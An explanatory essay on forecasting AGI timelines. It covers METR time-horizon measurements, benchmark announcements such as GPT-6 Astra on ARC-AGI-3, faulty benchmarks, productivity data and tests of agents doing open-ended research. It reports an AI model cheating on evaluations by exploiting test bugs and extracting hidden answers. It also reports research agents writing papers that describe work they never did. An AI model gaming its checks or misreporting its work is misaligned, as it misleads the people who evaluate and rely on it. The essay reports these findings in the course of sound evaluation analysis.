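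Epoch later built a similar model without the biology. It estimates the computation needed from scaling laws, which are formulas for how an AI model's errors shrink as its developers use more computation. According to *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*, the default settings give a median of 2036, but those settings extend historical trends and do not represent the overall view of Epoch's staff. *Updating my AI timelines*, a LessWrong post from late 2022, gives both kinds of estimate, with a median of 2037 from a model and a personal median of 2047. The extra ten years allowed for regulation, unrelated catastrophes and a 15% chance of being "fundamentally wrong about all of this stuff". It is therefore worth checking whether a year quoted from a model is also the modeller's own estimate.

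### How METR measures a time horizon

Computation is an input, and a forecaster who relies on it has to guess how much will be enough. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures what the systems can do. It uses the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains that METR chose this measure because AI agents, which carry out a task over many steps, seem to have more trouble stringing steps together than with any single step. The time a task takes humans also strongly predicted whether a model would succeed.

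METR's 2026 suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with success criteria that a computer can check. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as quickly as they can, with the same instructions as the AI. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so two and eight hours average to four hours. For tasks without a reliable human time, METR mainly uses expert estimates.

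Each model attempts every task several times. METR then fits a logistic curve to the results, which slopes down from near 100% success on short tasks towards zero on long ones:

> P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task. METR fits h and β separately to each model's results. When t equals h, the formula gives 1/2, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly the success rate falls around h, and the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

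A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and agents usually finish them several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks. When METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at a little over two hours, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The series since GPT-4 looks like this:

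| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | on METR's chart from May 2026 | at least 16 hours |

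The first five values come from METR (2026), the January release of the current task suite. A later correction lowered the more recent values somewhat. When METR added Mythos Preview, it warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

To find the doubling time, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the number of doublings per year. Two rows of the table are enough for a rough estimate. The horizon rose from 1 hour to 5 hours 20 minutes in nine months, which is 2.4 doublings, or one about every 113 days. METR's fitted lines use more models, and the doubling time depends on where the line starts: 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023, and 89 days for those since 2024. It also depends on the choice of tasks, since the previous suite gave 109 days for models since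 2024.

### From 12 hours to a month of work

Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. Reaching 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, would take log₂(167/12) = 3.8 doublings from there. That is about 11 months if the horizon doubles every 89 days, or just under 25 months if it doubles every 196 days. Reaching a work-year of 2,000 hours would take 7.4 doublings, which is just under 22 months at the faster rate and almost four years at the slower one.

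The required success rate affects the forecast date as much as the target does. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, so a forecaster who wants 80% reliability starts from a value ten times lower.

| Target | Success rate | Doublings | 89 days each | 196 days each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours | 50% | 3.8 | January 2027 | February 2028 |
| 2,000 hours | 50% | 7.4 | November 2027 | January 2030 |
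| 167 hours | 80% | 7.2 | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| 2,000 hours | 80% | 10.7 | September 2028 | November 2031 |

All eight dates come from the same measurements of the same model, so someone who posts "month-long tasks by January" has picked the most favourable one.

The longer series has the advantage of covering several changes in how companies build AI. The recent one reflects the methods now in use but is based on only a handful of models. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January release, argues that the recent pace won't last. It attributes the speed to reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding successful attempts. Companies could increase this quickly while it was a small part of their spending on computation. Once it is a large part, it can grow only as fast as the total. The post predicted that companies would reach this point in 2026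 or 2027. Progress could also be faster than either trend implies. The doubling time may shorten, and METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models at nearly twice its earlier rate, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports.

METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites the news site The Information and reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months (110 days). Astra came out seven months after Opus 4.6. Extrapolating to that date gives a horizon of about 62 hours at the fast rate and about 25 at the slow rate, and a 40-hour week falls between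 them. The comparison is rough, because METR has added longer tasks and a "working week" in a news report is not a measurement with an uncertainty interval, but so far the slowdown has not clearly arrived.

### How solid is the starting value?

The January suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them. With so few long tasks, a handful of results can change the horizon a lot. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the previous suite had just 14 tasks in the range that mattered most, so one or two extra successes raised a model's horizon noticeably. It adds that a company could get those extra successes by training on similar problems, whether or not it had METR's chart in mind.

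In a March analysis of its own methods, METR (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 did unusually well on a few public machine-learning tasks. Without the public tasks, its horizon falls from 12 hours to just over 7. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR suspects that the drop mostly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

The same analysis explains a mistake that METR had corrected on 3 March. METR's curve-fitting included a penalty on steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too flat. For the strongest models, a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, so fixing the mistake lowered their horizons by up to 20%. Failures on very easy tasks also flatten the curve. When METR replaced Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with perfect scores, the curve became steeper and the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

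These errors move the forecast date by only a few months. A 20% cut is a third of a doubling, which delays the work-month by about one month at the fast rate and two at the slow one. Even the drop to 7 hours delays it by two to five months. The larger worry is that no task in the suite was longer than 30 hours, so a forecast for 167 hours depends on the trend continuing at lengths more than five times greater than any METR had tested.

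Cheating can matter far more than curve-fitting. METR (2026), in its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, found that the model exploited bugs in the tests more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup. In one task Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
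|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | outside the reliable range |

Sol was no better than Opus 4.6 had been in February if cheating counts as failure, but it had already passed the work-month if cheating counts as success. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which is sensible because a company that wants working software gains nothing from an exploit. But a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so the resulting estimate of 11.3 hours may be too low. METR considered none of the three numbers robust, and relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models.

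### Which horizon would amount to AGI?

No particular horizon is equivalent to AGI. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project could do in two hours. An experienced employee may need far less time for the same task, because a newcomer spends much of the time learning what the employee already knows. Jobs also involve other people, unclear goals and results that no program can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks.

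Most of the tasks are also about software, and AGI by any common definition covers much more. METR finds similar exponential growth in other fields but expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. If the horizon in some field is a hundred times shorter than in software and grows at the same rate, that field is 6.6 doublings behind, a delay of 19 months at 89 days per doubling or three and a half years at 196 days.

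The new November results included some tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can handle. He cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predict.

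On the other hand, an AI might not need a 2,000-hour horizon to replace someone for a year. Much of a year's work consists of separate pieces, and METR counts a thousand one-hour problems as one-hour tasks, not as one 1,000-hour task. Someone could therefore reasonably argue for a target of a week, a year or more. Going from a week (40 hours) to a year (2,000 hours) takes 5.6 doublings, so this choice alone can move the forecast by 16 months to three years.

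### Uplift and revenue

The AI Futures Project ran into the same problem when it used METR's horizons to forecast when an automated coder would arrive. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote that it was unclear which horizon would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite one would. They added two other measures, coding uplift and revenue.

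Uplift is the factor by which AI help speeds up a person's work. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so the forecasters assume that uplift minus 1 doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates are a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 when an automated coder arrives. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counted from August 2026, these estimates put the automated coder's arrival in May 2028.

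This method is attractive because its result depends less on the target. The project's full model puts the uplift of an automated coder at 32 instead of 20, which delays the date by only three or four months. The weak point is the estimate of current uplift. A METR experiment found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees, who may well be biased the other way, gave answers averaging 4. With Kokotajlo's other numbers unchanged, a current uplift of 1.2 gives May 2029 and an uplift of 4 gives September 2027. His doubling time is also partly a judgement. The surveys suggested about three and a half months, but he lengthened it out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

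Revenue is easier to measure, since companies count it in dollars. But it has the same flaw as the profit threshold in OpenAI's leaked documents, and no amount of revenue clearly shows that a company no longer needs programmers.

Lifland and colleagues were surprised that all three methods gave similar dates, and took this as a "somewhat encouraging sign" that their forecasts are robust. The agreement is weaker support than three independent forecasts would give, because the methods differ only in how they set the amount of progress an automated coder requires. All three then use the same model of computing power and research to turn that amount into a date, so if the model is wrong, all three dates will be wrong.

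The authors also weigh the evidence differently. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder was November 2027, Halstead's January 2029 and Lifland's January 2030, all assuming that companies go as fast as is technically feasible. Their 80% intervals differ much more, with Kokotajlo's ending in April 2030 and Lifland's in October 2070.

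## Checking what a benchmark announcement shows

Establishing a trend takes many measurements, but most news about AI progress reports a single new result. A company releases a model and publishes its scores on several benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for testing AI systems. If one score is high enough, some people take it as a sign that AGI is close or has already arrived.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and wrote in its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", meaning that the test has almost no room left to show improvement. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small puzzle games without instructions. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and must work out the rules and the goal by trying a few possible actions. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested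 at the launch that people may one day date the creation of AGI to about this time, and that "it might be about this model". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out that the launch materials contain no formal claim of AGI.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which makes the benchmark, published its own results the same day. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 99.9% with a setup that uses OpenAI's own memory features and 62.7% with the standard setup, which is the same for every company. The foundation called Astra a major advance but added, "we are not claiming that it is AGI".

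Buntz (2026) put both results in the title, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*. ASCII announced in its headline, *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*, that Astra had surpassed humans at tackling the unknown, and gave the lower score only in the text. Many outlets compared Astra's 99.9% with the custom adapter to the 7.8% that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored with the standard setup. The Next Web, one of those outlets, later explained the error in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

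### Who ran the test

ARC Prize tested Astra itself, so neither score relies on OpenAI's own testing. OpenAI ran many of the other tests in the launch post, and some of those scores changed after the post was published. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compares archived copies of the post. On Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, the score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was 87.8% in the first copy, 78% three hours later and 83% the next day. A later version of OpenAI's table gives 87.8% again. Tier 4 has only 43 problems, so the ten-point drop is about four problems.

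OpenAI told Forlini that most scores vary by a few points from run to run. A lead of two or three points in a launch table therefore means very little. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning a test under different conditions to get the highest score. But some of the changes favoured Anthropic's models and OpenAI reversed others, so the evidence of deliberate inflation is weak.

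It also matters who paid for the test. In December 2024, OpenAI showed its o3 model scoring just over 25% on FrontierMath, where earlier models had scored less than 2%. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had apparently told its maker, Epoch AI, not to disclose this until the day of the demonstration. Readers needed to know about the funding to decide how much independent checking to ask for, even though it doesn't make the score false.

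### Which tasks

ARC-AGI-3 has three sets of games, according to ARC Prize's 2026 paper *ARC-AGI-3*. Anyone can play the 25 public games. Another 55 are semi-private. ARC Prize uses them to test companies' models over the internet, so there is a small risk that they leak. It keeps the last 55 fully private for a competition.

A score on the public games is poor evidence of progress, because they are easier than the semi-private ones and ARC Prize has released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves. With the standard setup, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. Both of Astra's headline scores come from the semi-private set.

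### Harness and budget

The harness is the software around a model during a test, which supplies its tools, memory and number of attempts. In ARC Prize's standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The "Provider Adapter" harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves, and condenses the record when it gets too long. ARC Prize ran Astra with both, at several levels of reasoning effort:

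| Reasoning effort | Standard harness score | Provider Adapter score | Standard harness cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained why memory matters so much. The official harness threw away Sol's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

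The same experiment shows that The Next Web's title goes too far. With similar memory settings, Sol got 38.3% on the easier games and Astra got 99.9% on the harder ones, so the model made a large difference too. Live Science's report that Astra's scores relied on "heavy prompt optimization" doesn't match the setup either. The adapter changes what the model remembers, and OpenAI uses the same settings in its products.

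A harness built by hand for particular games would deserve more suspicion. In ARC Prize's early tests, one such harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one public game but left it at 0% on another. The people who built the harness had in effect solved part of the first game themselves.

The adapter result is better for judging what Astra can do in a product, but measuring progress between models requires using the same harness for each. With the same harness, Sol scores 7.8%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scores 30.2% and Astra scores 62.7%. In its table, OpenAI puts Astra's 99.9% next to the other two models' standard scores and mentions its own harness in a footnote. According to The Next Web, Nvidia has since built a harness that lets Opus 5 clear every level.

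The budget matters because some definitions of AGI include a cost limit. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they solved, so Astra cost roughly twenty times as much as a human tester. The LEAP panel's definition of AGI allows at most five times the cost of a person.

### The human baseline

ARC Prize states that humans can solve 100% of the games. This means that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished it, so a typical person might score below 100%.

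The score also measures more than whether the player finishes. For each level, ARC Prize compares the number of actions the AI took with the median among the people who completed that level:

> level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

A model that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25% for the level. At five times as many, it gets 4% and ARC Prize stops the attempt. Later levels count for more, and ARC Prize caps the credit for beating the baseline.

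OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low human score, but the estimate is plausible because the baseline leaves out everyone who failed to complete a level. If it is about right, Astra's 62.7% is probably above the average tester's score, especially since the semi-private games are harder for people as well. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels. "Surpasses humans" therefore fairly describes how few actions Astra needed in these games, but not its cost or its abilities elsewhere.

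### Tasks seen in training

A model that has seen the answers during training can score well without the ability the test is meant to measure. ARC Prize believes something close to this happened with its two earlier benchmarks. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained grids of numbers but did not mention ARC or colours. The model still called 3 green and 6 magenta in its reasoning, matching the colour code in ARC tasks.

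Companies can also train for a test without access to its tasks. They can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on the correct ones. ARC Prize made the private ARC-AGI-3 games unlike the public ones to make this harder. OpenAI says its harness settings "do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3", but that doesn't cover Astra's training data.

One way to check a benchmark score is to test the model on new tasks written after its training ended. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that models had already read about those flaws, so it built a second version from flaws found between June and August 2026. Astra's score fell to 39.0%, and Sol's fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. The newer flaws may also have been harder to exploit, so memory may not explain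 the whole drop. Astra still scored higher than Sol on the new tasks, which suggests that its improvement was real even though the perfect score exaggerated its ability.

### Faulty tests

Sometimes the benchmark itself is wrong. SWE-bench takes real bug reports from open-source software and asks a model to write a fix, which must pass tests that the model can't see. SWE-bench Verified is a selection of 500 of these problems, each of which three engineers had checked. Auditors still found many faults in it, as they did in two other prominent benchmarks:

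| Benchmark | What the auditors covered | Share with faults |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 problems, which o3 often failed | 59.4% of the 138 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 public tasks | 27.4% (AI-assisted review) or 34.1% (engineers) |
| FrontierMath | 350 problems | 42% |

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports flaws in 59.4% of the problems that a strong model often failed. This figure is easy to misquote, because the flawed problems make up only 16% of the full set, or about 82 problems. Many of their tests rejected correct fixes, for example because the fix didn't use a function name that the bug report never mentioned. If none of the 82 could be solved legitimately, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. OpenAI also found that models from three companies could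 reproduce details of some problems or their fixes from memory.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 34.1% of the tasks are broken, only 65.9% are sound, so at least 14 points of the 80.3% came from broken tasks. With the lower estimate of 27.4% broken, the minimum is about 8 points. Some broken tasks are too easy because their tests accept incomplete fixes. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied the solutions from the projects' histories.

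Epoch AI found the FrontierMath errors itself and released a corrected set on 12 June 2026, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. A breakdown on systems-analysis.ru lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed. Tier 4, the hardest part, went from 50 problems to 43. Scores rose after the correction, but the ranking of models stayed much the same, according to Epoch's posts in backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Comparing an old score with a new one therefore makes progress look faster than it was. In all three cases, the faults had also made the strongest models look worse than they were on some problems, so an audit isn't necessarily a reason to expect AGI later.

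### Why 2% to 4% can be a large step

Even when benchmark scores are sound, the difference between two of them can be a misleading measure of progress. The tasks in a benchmark vary in difficulty, and a weak model solves only the easiest few, so early improvements add little to its score. The score climbs quickly as the model starts to solve tasks of average difficulty, then slows when only the hardest are left. It therefore follows an S-curve, like the one METR fits to success rates on tasks of different lengths.

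Log-odds turn the S-curve into something closer to a straight line. If p is the share of tasks solved:

> log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A rise from 2% to 4% increases the log-odds by 0.71, from −3.89 to −3.18. A rise from 10% to 20% increases them by nearly the same amount, 0.81. A rise from 10% to 12% adds two percentage points, as the rise from 2% to 4% does, but increases the log-odds by only 0.20.

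Suppose a model scores 2% on a new benchmark and its successor scores 4% three months later. One forecaster expects the score to keep rising by two points every three months, and another expects its log-odds to keep rising by 0.71 over the same interval.

| Months after the first score | Constant percentage points | Constant log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 3 | 4% | 4% |
| 6 | 6% | 8% |
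| 12 | 10% | 26% |
| 18 | 14% | 60% |
| 24 | 18% | 86% |

The two forecasts hardly differ at six months, but at two years one forecaster expects the benchmark to be nearly solved and the other expects barely any progress on it.

Todd says he made this kind of mistake. In August 2025 he predicted that the best score on FrontierMath would be 32% by the end of 2026. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also blames his low forecast on uncertainty about whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. Epoch's correction probably accounts for part of the final rise.

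Log-odds also have limits, because they may not rise at a constant rate and they exaggerate tiny differences near 0% and 100%. With the adapter, Astra scored 98.6% at one effort setting and 99.9% at another. Those scores are 2.7 apart in log-odds, about as far apart as 10% and 60%. On ARC-AGI-3, log-odds are only a rough guide because the score depends on efficiency as well as the share of levels solved.

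### The dispute over saturation

ARC-AGI-1, the first benchmark in the series, went unbeaten from 2019 to 2024. ARC-AGI-2 appeared in March 2025, and Astra scored 95% on it eighteen months later. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5% to 62.7% on the standard harness in about six months.

Sceptics think AI models come to score well on benchmarks because the tests are narrow and companies train for them. ARC-AGI-3 games have fixed rules and a definite end, and a computer can check whether the player has won. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the result impressive but expects "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks". Other scores in OpenAI's own table support him. A general leap in ability should have raised those scores as well, but Astra scored 61.2 to Sol's 60.9 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, and 60.3% to Sol's 59.9%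 on LifeSciBench, a life-science benchmark.

Others see the speed itself as evidence of general progress. A company can train for a familiar test, but private games designed to differ from the public ones are harder to train for. FrontierMath's problems are unpublished, and Tier 4 was meant to be research-level mathematics. The original Tier 4 problems were complete in June 2025, and Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set in September 2026. OpenAI also credits Astra with helping to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart. The best previous bound was 240, so the proof was new and Astra could not have memorised it.

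Sceptics have trouble explaining results like these, but the other side is choosing from a biased sample, because people talk much more about the benchmarks that AI solves than about those where a new model gains half a point. The record so far is good evidence that AI is getting better at unfamiliar problems whose answers can be checked, but much weaker evidence that it is getting better at work with unclear goals and no automatic scoring. A new test of that kind of work, with tasks that no company had seen, would do more to settle the dispute than another solved puzzle set.

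### From a score to a date

Extending a trend requires a growth rate and a target level, and a single announcement gives neither. Results from several models tested on the same harness can give a rate, but extending it only predicts when models will saturate the benchmark, after which the benchmark can't measure further progress.

No score on ARC-AGI-3 shows that a system is AGI. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and said when it launched the benchmark that saturating it would not be proof of AGI. OpenAI's charter uses a different standard, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which ARC-AGI-3's puzzle games don't test. GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, comes closer to testing it, but OpenAI reported no GDPval result for Astra, as the news site EconoTimes (2026) notes.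 Brockman may be right about Astra, but the 99.9% score doesn't show that he is.

A result can still undermine a reason for expecting AGI late. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize expected AI to need many more actions than people, even in games it could solve. Astra disproved that within months. Anyone who forecast a late date because they thought AI was slow to learn unfamiliar rules should now move that date earlier. Someone who expects a long delay because of robotics, or because real jobs are messy, has much less reason to change their forecast.

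## Weighing the evidence for longer timelines

People give many reasons for expecting AGI late, including messy jobs and slow robotics. Forum threads often mix such reasons with a different claim, that AI will change the economy slowly however capable it becomes. People can hold either view without the other. An economist might expect AGI in 2030 and ordinary growth until 2045, because firms take years to reorganise. A computer scientist might think AGI is forty years off and still expect today's models to remove many office jobs by 2030. Evidence of slow economic effects counts against an early AGI only if something connects the two, such as a definition that requires AGI to have earned large profits.

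### Much more code, few more releases

Researchers have measured the gap between AI's abilities and its results most closely in software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They used public activity and internal Microsoft records to identify when each developer started using an AI tool. They matched each one with a similar developer who had been active in the same week a year earlier, because people who appear not to use AI today may be using it privately. They then compared the changes in output 21 to 30 weeks later.

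Autocomplete tools suggest code as the programmer types, interactive agents write and edit code alongside the programmer, and autonomous agents work on a task alone. The table shows how much each kind of tool added. A commit is a saved batch of changes, a pull request is a request for colleagues to review changes, and a release is a version published for use.

| Tool | Lines of code | Commits | Pull requests | Releases |
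|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | +228% | +36% | +11% | +10% |
| Interactive agents | +741% | +109% | +65% | +20% |
| Autonomous agents | +658% | +34% | +72% | not measured |

Adding up the columns gives the widely quoted totals of about 180% more commits and about 30% more releases. The paper's abstract and Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* present these two numbers together, but the numbers cover different tools. Autonomous agents cannot publish a release, so the 30% comes from the other two kinds of tool, which raised commits by about 140%, still a much larger increase than in releases.

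Developers may adopt a new tool just when they are getting busier, which would exaggerate its effect. Demirer and colleagues checked this with two products that contain no AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, and Docker, a tool for packaging software, raised them by 23%. This timing therefore probably explains only a small part of the 109% increase for interactive agents.

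The economists' explanation is that people still review, test and publish the code, and this work limits the total. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one makes up very poorly for a lack of the other. For a single stage of production, with both inputs given equal weight for illustration, the formula is:

> output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

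If both inputs start at 1, output is 1. If AI then supplies unlimited code while human reviewing and testing stay at 1, the first term disappears and output rises only to the cube root of 2, or 1.26. But if AI doubles the reviewing and testing as well as the code, output doubles. The bottleneck exists because people still do some of the work, which an AGI could do too. These results are good evidence against assuming that software output has tripled because coding has, but they provide little evidence about when AI will be able to do the rest.

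The effect is also changing. Among developers who adopted Anthropic's Claude Code in its first three weeks, the increase in commits held steady for months, then rose sharply when Claude Opus 4.5 came out in late 2025. Older estimates are much smaller. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025) used a classifier for AI-written code to estimate that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States but had raised quarterly code output by only 3.6%.

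Demirer and colleagues also counted new apps in four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, but their total use in the first three months after launch had not. Apps with almost no users made up a growing share. But the marketplaces don't include software that companies write for themselves, and there may be a lot of it. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), which reports McKinsey's annual survey, found that 32% of respondents' organisations had decided against buying a software product or feature because they could build it with coding agents.

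### Profits and productivity

Sceptics often quote a figure from the same survey. In May and June 2026, McKinsey asked 1,719 people at all levels of their organisations whether AI had contributed to earnings before interest and taxes. Only 37% said it had contributed anything, about the same as a year earlier, although the share of large organisations scaling up AI agents had grown from 27% to 40%. Eight in ten respondents said AI made them personally more productive.

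These answers are respondents' impressions rather than figures from company accounts. The 37% is a share of companies, so it wouldn't change if AI's contribution doubled at every company that already had one. The share of respondents who credit AI with at least 5% of earnings and call its value significant also stayed flat, at about 6%, which is better evidence of stagnation. People inside companies have also been expecting too much too soon. In 2025, 32% of respondents predicted that AI would shrink their organisation's workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% reported that it had. The share predicting cuts for the coming year has since risen to 39%.

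National statistics show no clear break either. US output per hour grew 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports average growth of 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019. The 3.6% in its headline is one quarter's growth expressed as an annual rate. The period of faster growth began about three years before ChatGPT, so AI can't be the whole explanation, and growth over the latest year was no higher than the average for that period.

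### Research without an answer key

Evidence about what AI cannot yet do bears more directly on the date of AGI. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One question was how language models' personas are structured and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a table-reading model have changed in character. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and rented processors. The original researchers then graded its work as if reviewing it for a conference.

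The two papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents handled the engineering well, repairing crashed machines and running hundreds of experiments without help, but they showed poor judgement about what to do with the results. On the second question, the agent considered six approaches and dropped them all within fourteen hours. It had 110 hours left before the original deadline but never changed direction again, and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded it, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

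The agents could request reviews from a separate AI that saw only the finished paper, and across fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

*Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, by an overlapping group (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues), describes an earlier test in which an agent built and published an iPhone app with just two errors, one of which needed human help. Building an app is a long task, but it is usually clear whether the app works. The contrast suggests that the difficulty lies more in deciding what would count as a good answer than in the number of steps.

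Two papers are a tiny sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work and had their own preferred answers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. But the result did not seem certain beforehand. Twelve collaborators gave the agents a median 30% chance of earning at least a weak acceptance, and most wrongly expected the engineering to break down. When the team repeated one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, most of the same failures appeared, although Sol used its whole budget in just over two days.

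A larger test followed in October. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, to propose unpublished follow-ups to 15 of their own papers and to state what a successful one must contain. Nine agents each attempted all 15. None of the 135 resulting papers met every condition, and 114 failed a check for honesty, often because they described work that the agent had never done. The results for the six strongest models were:

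| Model | Papers that passed the honesty check | Project conditions met, on average | Papers that met at least 90% of the success conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 15 | 60% | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 15 | 67% | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 15 | 71% | 2 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 of 15 | 75% | 3 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 of 15 | 80% | 3 of 15 |
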